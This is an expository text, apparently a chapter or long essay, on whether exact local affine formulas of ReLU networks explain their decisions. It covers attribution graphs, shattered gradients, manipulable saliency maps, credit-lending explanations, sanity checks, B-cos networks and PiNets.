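These effects are the edges of an attribution graph, which runs from the prompt tokens, through the features, to the predicted token. In the small ReLU network, the corresponding edges into v1 at A would be 3 from u1 and -2 from u2, which add up to v1's summed input of 1. No edge passes through an activation function, so there is no quotient to choose inside an MLP. Attention still involves such a choice, and the graph treats the attention weights as given.

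The graph doesn't explain why a head attended to one token and not another, which can be the main step in a computation, as it is in an induction head. The corrections enter the graph as sources, without explanation of where they come from. Features that stayed inactive don't appear, even if their inactivity mattered. The features may also compute the right MLP output differently from the original MLPs. Without the corrections, the largest set of features for an 18-layer test model predicted the same next token as the original on only about half of the prompts.

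Because of these gaps, Ameisen and colleagues check the graphs by changing features in the original model. The companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), gives an example. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin", and the graph contains a group of Texas features between "Dallas" and the answer. Suppressing this group made "Austin" less likely, and replacing it with the California features from another prompt changed the answer to "Sacramento".

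This is stronger evidence than an exact reconstruction, because the graph predicted how the original model would respond to a change, and that prediction could have been wrong. The evidence covers only the features and the size of change that the experimenters tried. A graph can still be misleading over several steps, as u1's contribution was in the small network, where it was positive even though deleting u1 raised the output. Ameisen and colleagues compared how changes spread through the original model and through its replacement, and found that the differences built up from layer to layer.

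## Whether an exact local formula explains a decision

Lenders have to justify what their models decide, and the local formula of a ReLU network looks well suited to the job. Sudjianto and Zhang (2024), in *Model Validation Practice in Banking*, recommend it on grounds that come down to three steps:

1. Around any input, a ReLU network equals an affine formula.
2. People can interpret an affine formula.
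3. The formula therefore explains the decision exactly, so approximations such as LIME and SHAP are unnecessary.

They claim only that the network is interpretable locally. To understand a model as a whole, they recommend models built from the separate effects of single inputs and pairs of inputs. The claim matters legally because, as they note, the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit. A 2022 circular from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated that using an opaque algorithm does not excuse a lender from giving those reasons.

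The first step is correct at every regular input. But the formula may apply to very few other inputs, its coefficients may be hard to interpret, and the decision may depend on things the formula leaves out.

### How far the formula reaches

The small network has seven regions, each with its own formula.

| Open units in the first layer | Further condition | Output | Coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
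| u1 and u2 | x2 below 0.5 | 2 - 2 x2 | (0, -2) |
| u1 and u2 | x2 between 0.5 and 1.5 | 2 x2 | (0, 2) |
| u1 and u2 | x2 above 1.5 | 4 x2 - 3 | (0, 4) |
| u1 | x1 + x2 below 2 | x1 + x2 + 1 | (1, 1) |
| u1 | x1 + x2 above 2 | 2 x1 + 2 x2 - 1 | (2, 2) |
| u2 | none | x1 - x2 + 2 | (1, -1) |
| None | none | 1 | (0, 0) |

The output is continuous across the boundaries between regions, but the coefficients change abruptly. The inputs (2, 0.49) and (2, 0.51) both give an output of 1.02, but the coefficient of x2 is -2 at the first and +2 at the second. Two applicants with nearly identical data and identical scores would therefore receive exact but opposite explanations of how x2 affects the score.

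Sudjianto and colleagues tested each formula outside its region by applying it to the whole training set. For the two concentric circles, the formulas of the five largest regions had AUCs between 0.74 and 0.92 on their own points, but about 0.50 on all points, which is no better than guessing. For house prices, the mean squared error of the largest region's formula rose from 0.0025 to 0.036.

In the home-lending network, the formula of the largest region had an AUC of 0.79 on the loans in that region and 0.83 on all loans. The local AUC is probably lower because the loans in the region are similar to each other and so harder to rank. This formula is a useful explanation because it captures most of what the network has learnt about default, whereas each circle formula is just as exact but describes only a few points.

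### Shattered gradients

In deep networks with random weights, the coefficients at different inputs can be almost unrelated. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017) proves this by counting paths. For independent weights with mean zero, the covariance between the gradients at two inputs depends only on how many paths are open for both, for the same reason as in the path kernel.

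Suppose each layer has N units, the weights have variance 2/N, half the units are open for each of two inputs, and a quarter are open for both. Each layer then multiplies the variance of each input's gradient by N/2 · 2/N = 1 and the covariance between the two gradients by N/4 · 2/N = 1/2. After L layers, the correlation between the gradients is 1/2^L, or about 0.001 for ten layers.

A skip connection adds a route around each layer that no gate can close. The variance then grows by a factor of 1 + 1 = 2 per layer and the covariance by 1 + 1/2 = 3/2, so the correlation is (3/4)^L, or 0.06 for ten layers. With batch normalisation as well, the correlation falls much more slowly, roughly as 1/√L. The theory predicts 0.1 for 100 layers, or 0.7 if the network also multiplies each block's output by 0.1.

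Experiments on untrained networks are consistent with this. Balduzzi and colleagues computed the gradients of networks with one input and 200 units per layer at 256 evenly spaced input values. With one hidden layer, the gradient varied like a random walk across these inputs, and with 24 layers it resembled white noise. The gradient of a 50-layer residual network still had visible structure. Convolutional networks showed the same pattern on CIFAR-10 images.

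Both the theory and these measurements concern untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce the effect. The theory also assumes that the two inputs share open units only as often as chance would predict, which is unrealistic for nearly identical images. But the same calculation works for similar inputs. If they share a fraction q of their open units in each of the L layers, the correlation is q^L. With 50 layers, this is 0.61 for q = 0.99 and 0.08 for q = 0.95, so opening or closing a few units per layer can change most of the gradient in a deep network without skip connections.

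As a remedy, Balduzzi and colleagues propose starting training from a network with a single affine formula. They arrange the units in pairs with opposite summed inputs and opposite outgoing weights. Since ReLU(z) - ReLU(-z) = z, each pair initially acts as a linear unit. On CIFAR-10, networks of about 200 layers that started this way did about as well as residual networks, while ordinary ReLU networks of that depth did worse than a linear model. The pairs stop acting as linear units as training changes their weights. The experiment measured accuracy, so it doesn't show how similar the final gradients were.

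### Attribution maps that small changes can move

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) altered 512 ImageNet photographs that the trained classifier SqueezeNet had labelled correctly and compared the attribution maps before and after. They tested plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which is related to relevance propagation and measures changes from a reference image.

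When every pixel value was randomly moved up or down by 8, on a scale from 0 to 255, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels stayed in the top 1,000. The predicted labels stayed the same and the network's confidence barely changed. The overlap is still far above the 2% or so that two unrelated rankings would give, and the overall shape of the maps didn't change much. Random noise mainly reorders pixels within the same parts of the image.

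Deliberate changes of the same size alter the explanation more. In one example, Ghorbani and colleagues moved the highlighted area from a truck to a cloud above it, while the network still recognised the truck. To find such changes, they had to replace each ReLU with a smooth approximation called the softplus. In a ReLU network, the coefficients are constant inside a region, so the derivative of a gradient map is zero there and gives no direction to search in. The altered images still worked on the original ReLU network because they lay in different regions from the unaltered ones. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three methods to manipulate, probably because it averages over many regions.

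Small changes to an input can switch gates partly because the input has so many values. If a unit's weight vector has length 1 and is spread evenly over d inputs, each weight has size 1/√d. Changing every input by ε, with signs chosen so that the effects add up, then changes the unit's sum by ε√d. For an ImageNet photograph with 150,528 values, the sum changes by about 388 times as much as each value.

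Dombrowski and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that an attacker can choose an image's new explanation map almost freely. They changed images imperceptibly so that one image's map resembled that of a different image, while the network's output stayed nearly the same. They attributed this to the curvature of the network's function, which bounds how fast the gradient can change.

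Ghorbani and colleagues point out that the saliency maps are correct both before and after the change to the input, and that the network itself is fragile. This is true for the plain gradient, and it defends the first step of the argument. But it doesn't help someone who wants to know why the network recognised a truck, because the explanation changes even though the network still classifies the image as a truck.

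### Smoothing and larger regions

One reply is to smooth the explanation. Dombrowski and colleagues compute the map with softplus units instead of ReLUs, which makes it much harder to manipulate. They prove that, for a single unit, this substitution is equivalent to averaging the ReLU's gradient over noisy copies of the input. The soft gates of Satkiewicz and colleagues have a similar effect.

But smoothing gives up exactness, and the average can mislead. In the small network, the coefficient of x2 changes from -2 to 2 as x2 increases through the input (2, 0.5), so changing x2 in either direction raises the output. Averaging over symmetric noise in x2 gives a coefficient of 0, which wrongly suggests that x2 doesn't matter.

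Another reply is to give the network larger regions. Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, train ReLU networks to keep region boundaries away from the data. The distance from an input to a unit's switching boundary, measured with the current formula, is the absolute value of the unit's summed input divided by the length of that sum's gradient. At A, the smallest of these distances is 0.5, for both v1 and v2. Training that increases the smallest distance makes each exact formula apply to more of the surrounding inputs, but it also limits how much the network's slope can change near the data, so there is a trade-off with accuracy.

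A third reply is to merge regions with similar formulas, as Sudjianto and colleagues do, but the result is a new model. Each of these replies gives up either the exact formula or the original network.

### Whether people can read the formula

The credit data have 35 inputs, so an applicant's formula fits on a page. The formula for an ImageNet classifier has 150,528 coefficients for each class score, which is too many to read one at a time, so people view them as an image instead.

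Even a short formula can be hard to interpret if the inputs are correlated. Suppose x1 and x2 are equal for every applicant. The formulas x1 + x2 + 1, 2 x1 + 1 and 5 x1 - 3 x2 + 1 then give every applicant the same score, but the coefficient of x2 is 1, 0 or -3. The matrix product gives the exact formula the network uses. But all three fit the training data equally well, so which one the network learns depends on the starting weights and the training method. If it learns the third, a lender could correctly tell applicants that a high x2 lowered their score, but could also have trained an equally good network in which it raised their score.

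*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders and colleagues, 2020) generalises this result. It shows how to construct, for any classifier, another that behaves the same on the data but has almost arbitrary attribution maps. A company could use such a classifier to hide its reliance on a sensitive input, a risk the paper calls "fairwashing". Sudjianto and colleagues acknowledge that correlated inputs make many coefficients hard to interpret, and they penalise large coefficients when fitting their merged models. This stabilises the coefficients of the merged models, but not those of the network.

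Terms that cancel cause a different difficulty. *SpecXAI* (Druc, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2023) examined the local maps of the image classifiers AlexNet and VGG11. The coefficients for background pixels were often far from zero, but their contributions cancelled within each pixel. For example, a grey pixel with the value 0.5 in all three colours and coefficients of 3, -1 and -2 contributes nothing. If its red value rises to 0.6, it contributes 0.3. A map of coefficients would highlight the grey pixel, while a map of contributions would leave it blank. Both maps are correct, because the network is sensitive to the pixel's colour but the current colour adds nothing to the score.

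Druc and colleagues use the singular value decomposition to break the local map into a few patterns, which makes the coefficients easier to read. For a network that predicts the air resistance of cars from their shapes, the three most influential patterns highlighted areas such as the front, sides and roof, and different cars often shared the same patterns. The method worked less well for a photograph of an eagle in VGG11, where many patterns contributed and none dominated. The evidence is mostly selected pictures, and they did not test whether the patterns predict the effect of a change.

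The constant term can also account for much of the output, and an exact formula then doesn't attribute that share to any part of the input. Druc and colleagues trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then rebuild it, on pictures of rotated squares. The product of the coefficients and the input produced the square in networks without biases, but in networks with biases, the bias terms produced most of the square and the product only corrected the edges. The biases also produced most of the object in autoencoders for the car and wind-turbine shapes.

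### From the formula to the decision

Even a short formula with clear coefficients may not explain a decision. Suppose a lender uses the small network and approves applications with an output of at least 1.8. It refuses an applicant at (2, 0.7), whose output is 1.4. The local formula is 2 x2, which suggests that x2 is too low, and raising it to 0.9 would indeed lead to approval. But lowering x2 to 0.1 would also lead to approval, because the formula there is 2 - 2 x2. The applicant was refused because x2 is too close to 0.5, which no single region's formula shows.

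This problem also occurs in real networks. When Armenta used local formulas to find changes that should alter an image's predicted class, all 54 attempts failed. Explaining a larger change requires a method that covers several regions, as Integrated Gradients and SHAP try to do. Their values depend on a baseline and on a rule for dividing the change in output among the input features, but they cover changes that the local formula doesn't. An exact formula therefore replaces LIME for describing the network's slope at an input, but it can't replace every comparison between inputs.

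The formula also treats the gates as fixed and doesn't show how the input set them. Yadav and colleagues trained gated networks with a constant input, in which all the information about the image reaches the output through the gates. For these networks, the formula is exact but explains nothing about the decision. Ordinary ReLU networks fall between this case and a purely linear model, because the image affects both the gates and the values they pass.

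Adding the inequalities that keep the gates in their current positions would complete the explanation. For the credit network, with 160 hidden units and 35 inputs, that means up to 160 inequalities with 36 numbers each, or 5,760 numbers. Some inequalities will be redundant, as one of the four conditions for A's region was, but the rest are likely to be far too long for a letter to an applicant.

### Regions as units of meaning

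If the gates carry so much information, they may be a better starting point for interpretation than the coefficients. Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) proposed this in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*. Researchers usually look for meaning in single units or in directions, which are weighted combinations of units. But many units respond to several unrelated things, and a direction doesn't account for the nonlinear parts of a network. Black and colleagues suggest treating the regions into which later gates divide a layer's activations as the basic units of interpretation.

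The small network shows why a direction may not be enough. At A, the activations of the first hidden layer are (3, 2), and multiplying them by a positive factor s preserves their direction. The output is s + 1 until v2 closes at s = 2, and 2s - 1 after that. Moving in the same direction changes the output twice as fast beyond the wall, so the direction's meaning for the rest of the network depends on the region.

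Black and colleagues found that, in image classifiers and language models, groups of similar activations or gate patterns often had a single recognisable meaning, even where individual units did not. They also found that boundaries between linear regions were denser between inputs with different meanings than between inputs with similar ones.

A single region of a large network is usually too small to hold more than one example. In the first result, the units with a clear meaning are therefore clusters of regions, which depend partly on the researcher's clustering method. The second result is partly expected of any trained classifier, since its output has to change between classes and can only bend at the walls between regions. Neighbouring regions tend to have similar formulas because they differ in only a few gates, which is why directions often work well in practice.

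Later work mostly returned to directions. In December 2022, three of the paper's authors, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge, published an early report on using sparse autoencoders to find directions with a single meaning. This approach became much more popular than studying regions. Attribution graphs use features of this kind, which partly address the objection to directions because each feature has its own activation function and contributes only when active. The boundaries between the original network's regions still matter when someone changes a feature by a large amount.

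### Tests with random weights

Ruiz and colleagues randomised the last layer's weights to test whether an explanation depends on what the network has learnt. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random ones layer by layer, from the output down. The explanations from plain gradients and GradCAM changed along the way, but Guided Backpropagation kept producing nearly the same picture. They reached similar conclusions with networks trained on random labels.

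The coefficients of an exact formula are a product of the weights, so they can be expected to pass randomization-based sanity checks. These checks are also easy to pass. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder et al., 2023) showed that uninformative noise maps can get high scores because they are completely different each time they are generated.

They also argued that a map can legitimately stay similar when the upper layers are randomised, because the activations below do not change and strongly active units are still likely to contribute more than weak ones. The small network is an extreme case. With any output weights p and q, the coefficients at A are (0, 2(p - q)), so randomising these weights changes the size and perhaps the sign of x2's coefficient. A map of absolute values still correctly ranks x2 first unless p and q are equal.

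In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) raised a related objection about the tasks. If the object is the only prominent thing in a picture, good maps for two quite different networks may both highlight it. They built tasks without this problem and found that some of the original conclusions depended on the task.

These criticisms weaken the test as a way of ranking methods, but a map that barely changes when all the network's weights are randomized is still poor evidence of what the network learned.

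### Networks with readable linear maps

Instead of explaining an ordinary network, one can design a network whose input-dependent linear map is easier to read. B-cos networks, which Böhle, Fritz and Schiele introduced in 2022, replace the usual unit with

(w · x) · |cosine of the angle between w and x|^(B-1),

where w has length 1 and there is no bias. With B = 2 and w = (0.6, 0.8), the input (3, 4) points in the same direction as w and gives an output of 5. The input (5, 0) has the same length but gives only 3 · 0.6 = 1.8. Units respond strongly only to inputs that resemble their weights, so training pushes the weights to align with patterns in the data. If we freeze the cosine factors, the whole network becomes a linear map that reproduces the output, and its rows tend to look like the objects they detect.

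This map is frozen and is not the Jacobian, so it has the same limits as the frozen maps for language models. At (5, 0), its coefficients are (0.36, 0.48), while the derivatives are (0.36, 0.96). Both give 1.8 when multiplied by the input, because doubling the input doubles the output. But raising the second input from 0 to 0.1 raises the output by about 0.097, about twice the 0.048 that the frozen map gives.

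In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) address the number of coefficients by adding sparse autoencoders to trained B-cos networks. The network's activations must pass through 8,192 or 16,384 concepts, with at most 32 active at each position in the image. The concepts' contributions add up to the class score, and the pixels' contributions add up to each concept's activation. For a picture of a school bus, for instance, a concept for the colour yellow supplied 4.3% of the score. When the network mistook basketball for volleyball, the concepts supporting both classes included balls, jerseys and limbs.

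The sums are exact by construction, so tests that change the network are more informative than checking the sums. When Parchami-Araghi and colleagues removed concepts in order of their contribution, the class score and accuracy fell faster than when they ranked them by existing measures of importance. In one layer, a few concepts that contribute to every decision caused part of the drop, but ranking by contribution still worked better when those concepts were kept.

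In a study, 38 volunteers rated the concepts as more interpretable than individual channels of a B-cos network. Adding maps of where a concept was active in each image raised the ratings of early-layer concepts by about 0.5 on a five-point scale. However, this comparison includes only concepts that had scored 2.5 or less without the maps, and concepts chosen for their low ratings would tend to score higher with a second group of volunteers even without the maps.

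ImageNet accuracy fell by less than three percentage points relative to the original B-cos networks. This drop doesn't include any accuracy lost by using B-cos units in place of ordinary ones.

Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, object that the linear form of a B-cos network appears only after multiplying all its layers together. The same objection applies to the affine formula of a ReLU network. They argue that an explanation should be the last step in computing the prediction, and they build networks called PiNets that meet this requirement. An encoder and a decoder produce one coefficient for each pixel, and the output is a constant plus a scaled sum of the pixel values, each multiplied by its coefficient.

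Lobet and Chiaromonte's most important result is a negative one, from PiNets trained to decide whether an image of simple shapes contains a triangle. With a basic decoder, the network was accurate and its output was exactly linear in the pixels, but the coefficients identified triangles hardly better than chance. The researchers suggest that the network works out the answer early and then passes it through the decoder, which is easy because many different sets of coefficients give the same output at a single input. An exact, readable linear formula can therefore be useless as an explanation, even when the network uses it to compute its answer.

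A decoder that preserves the layout of the image solved most of this problem. The coefficients then highlighted the triangles, and averaging several networks or training them to give stable explanations improved the results further. Providing the correct areas for 25 images, 3% of the training set, also helped a lot. Training took about twice as long as for an ordinary classifier, but accuracy on these shapes did not fall.

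Lobet and Chiaromonte trained a PiNet on satellite images of floods, labeled only with the number of flooded and dry pixels in each image. The PiNet's coefficients scored 0.26 for overlap with the true flooded area, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the output of a similar network trained on complete flood maps scored 0.33. The PiNet's average error in the size of the flooded area was less than half the other network's, as one might expect from its training. These results are promising for mapping with few labels, but neither experiment is as demanding as ImageNet.

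A PiNet's formula also doesn't explain why its coefficients have the values they do. An encoder and a decoder compute the coefficients, and both are as hard to follow as any other deep network. Changing one pixel can change every coefficient. Lobet and Chiaromonte describe this as moving the black box from the features to the coefficients. Similarly, a ReLU network's local formula doesn't explain why its gates are open or closed.
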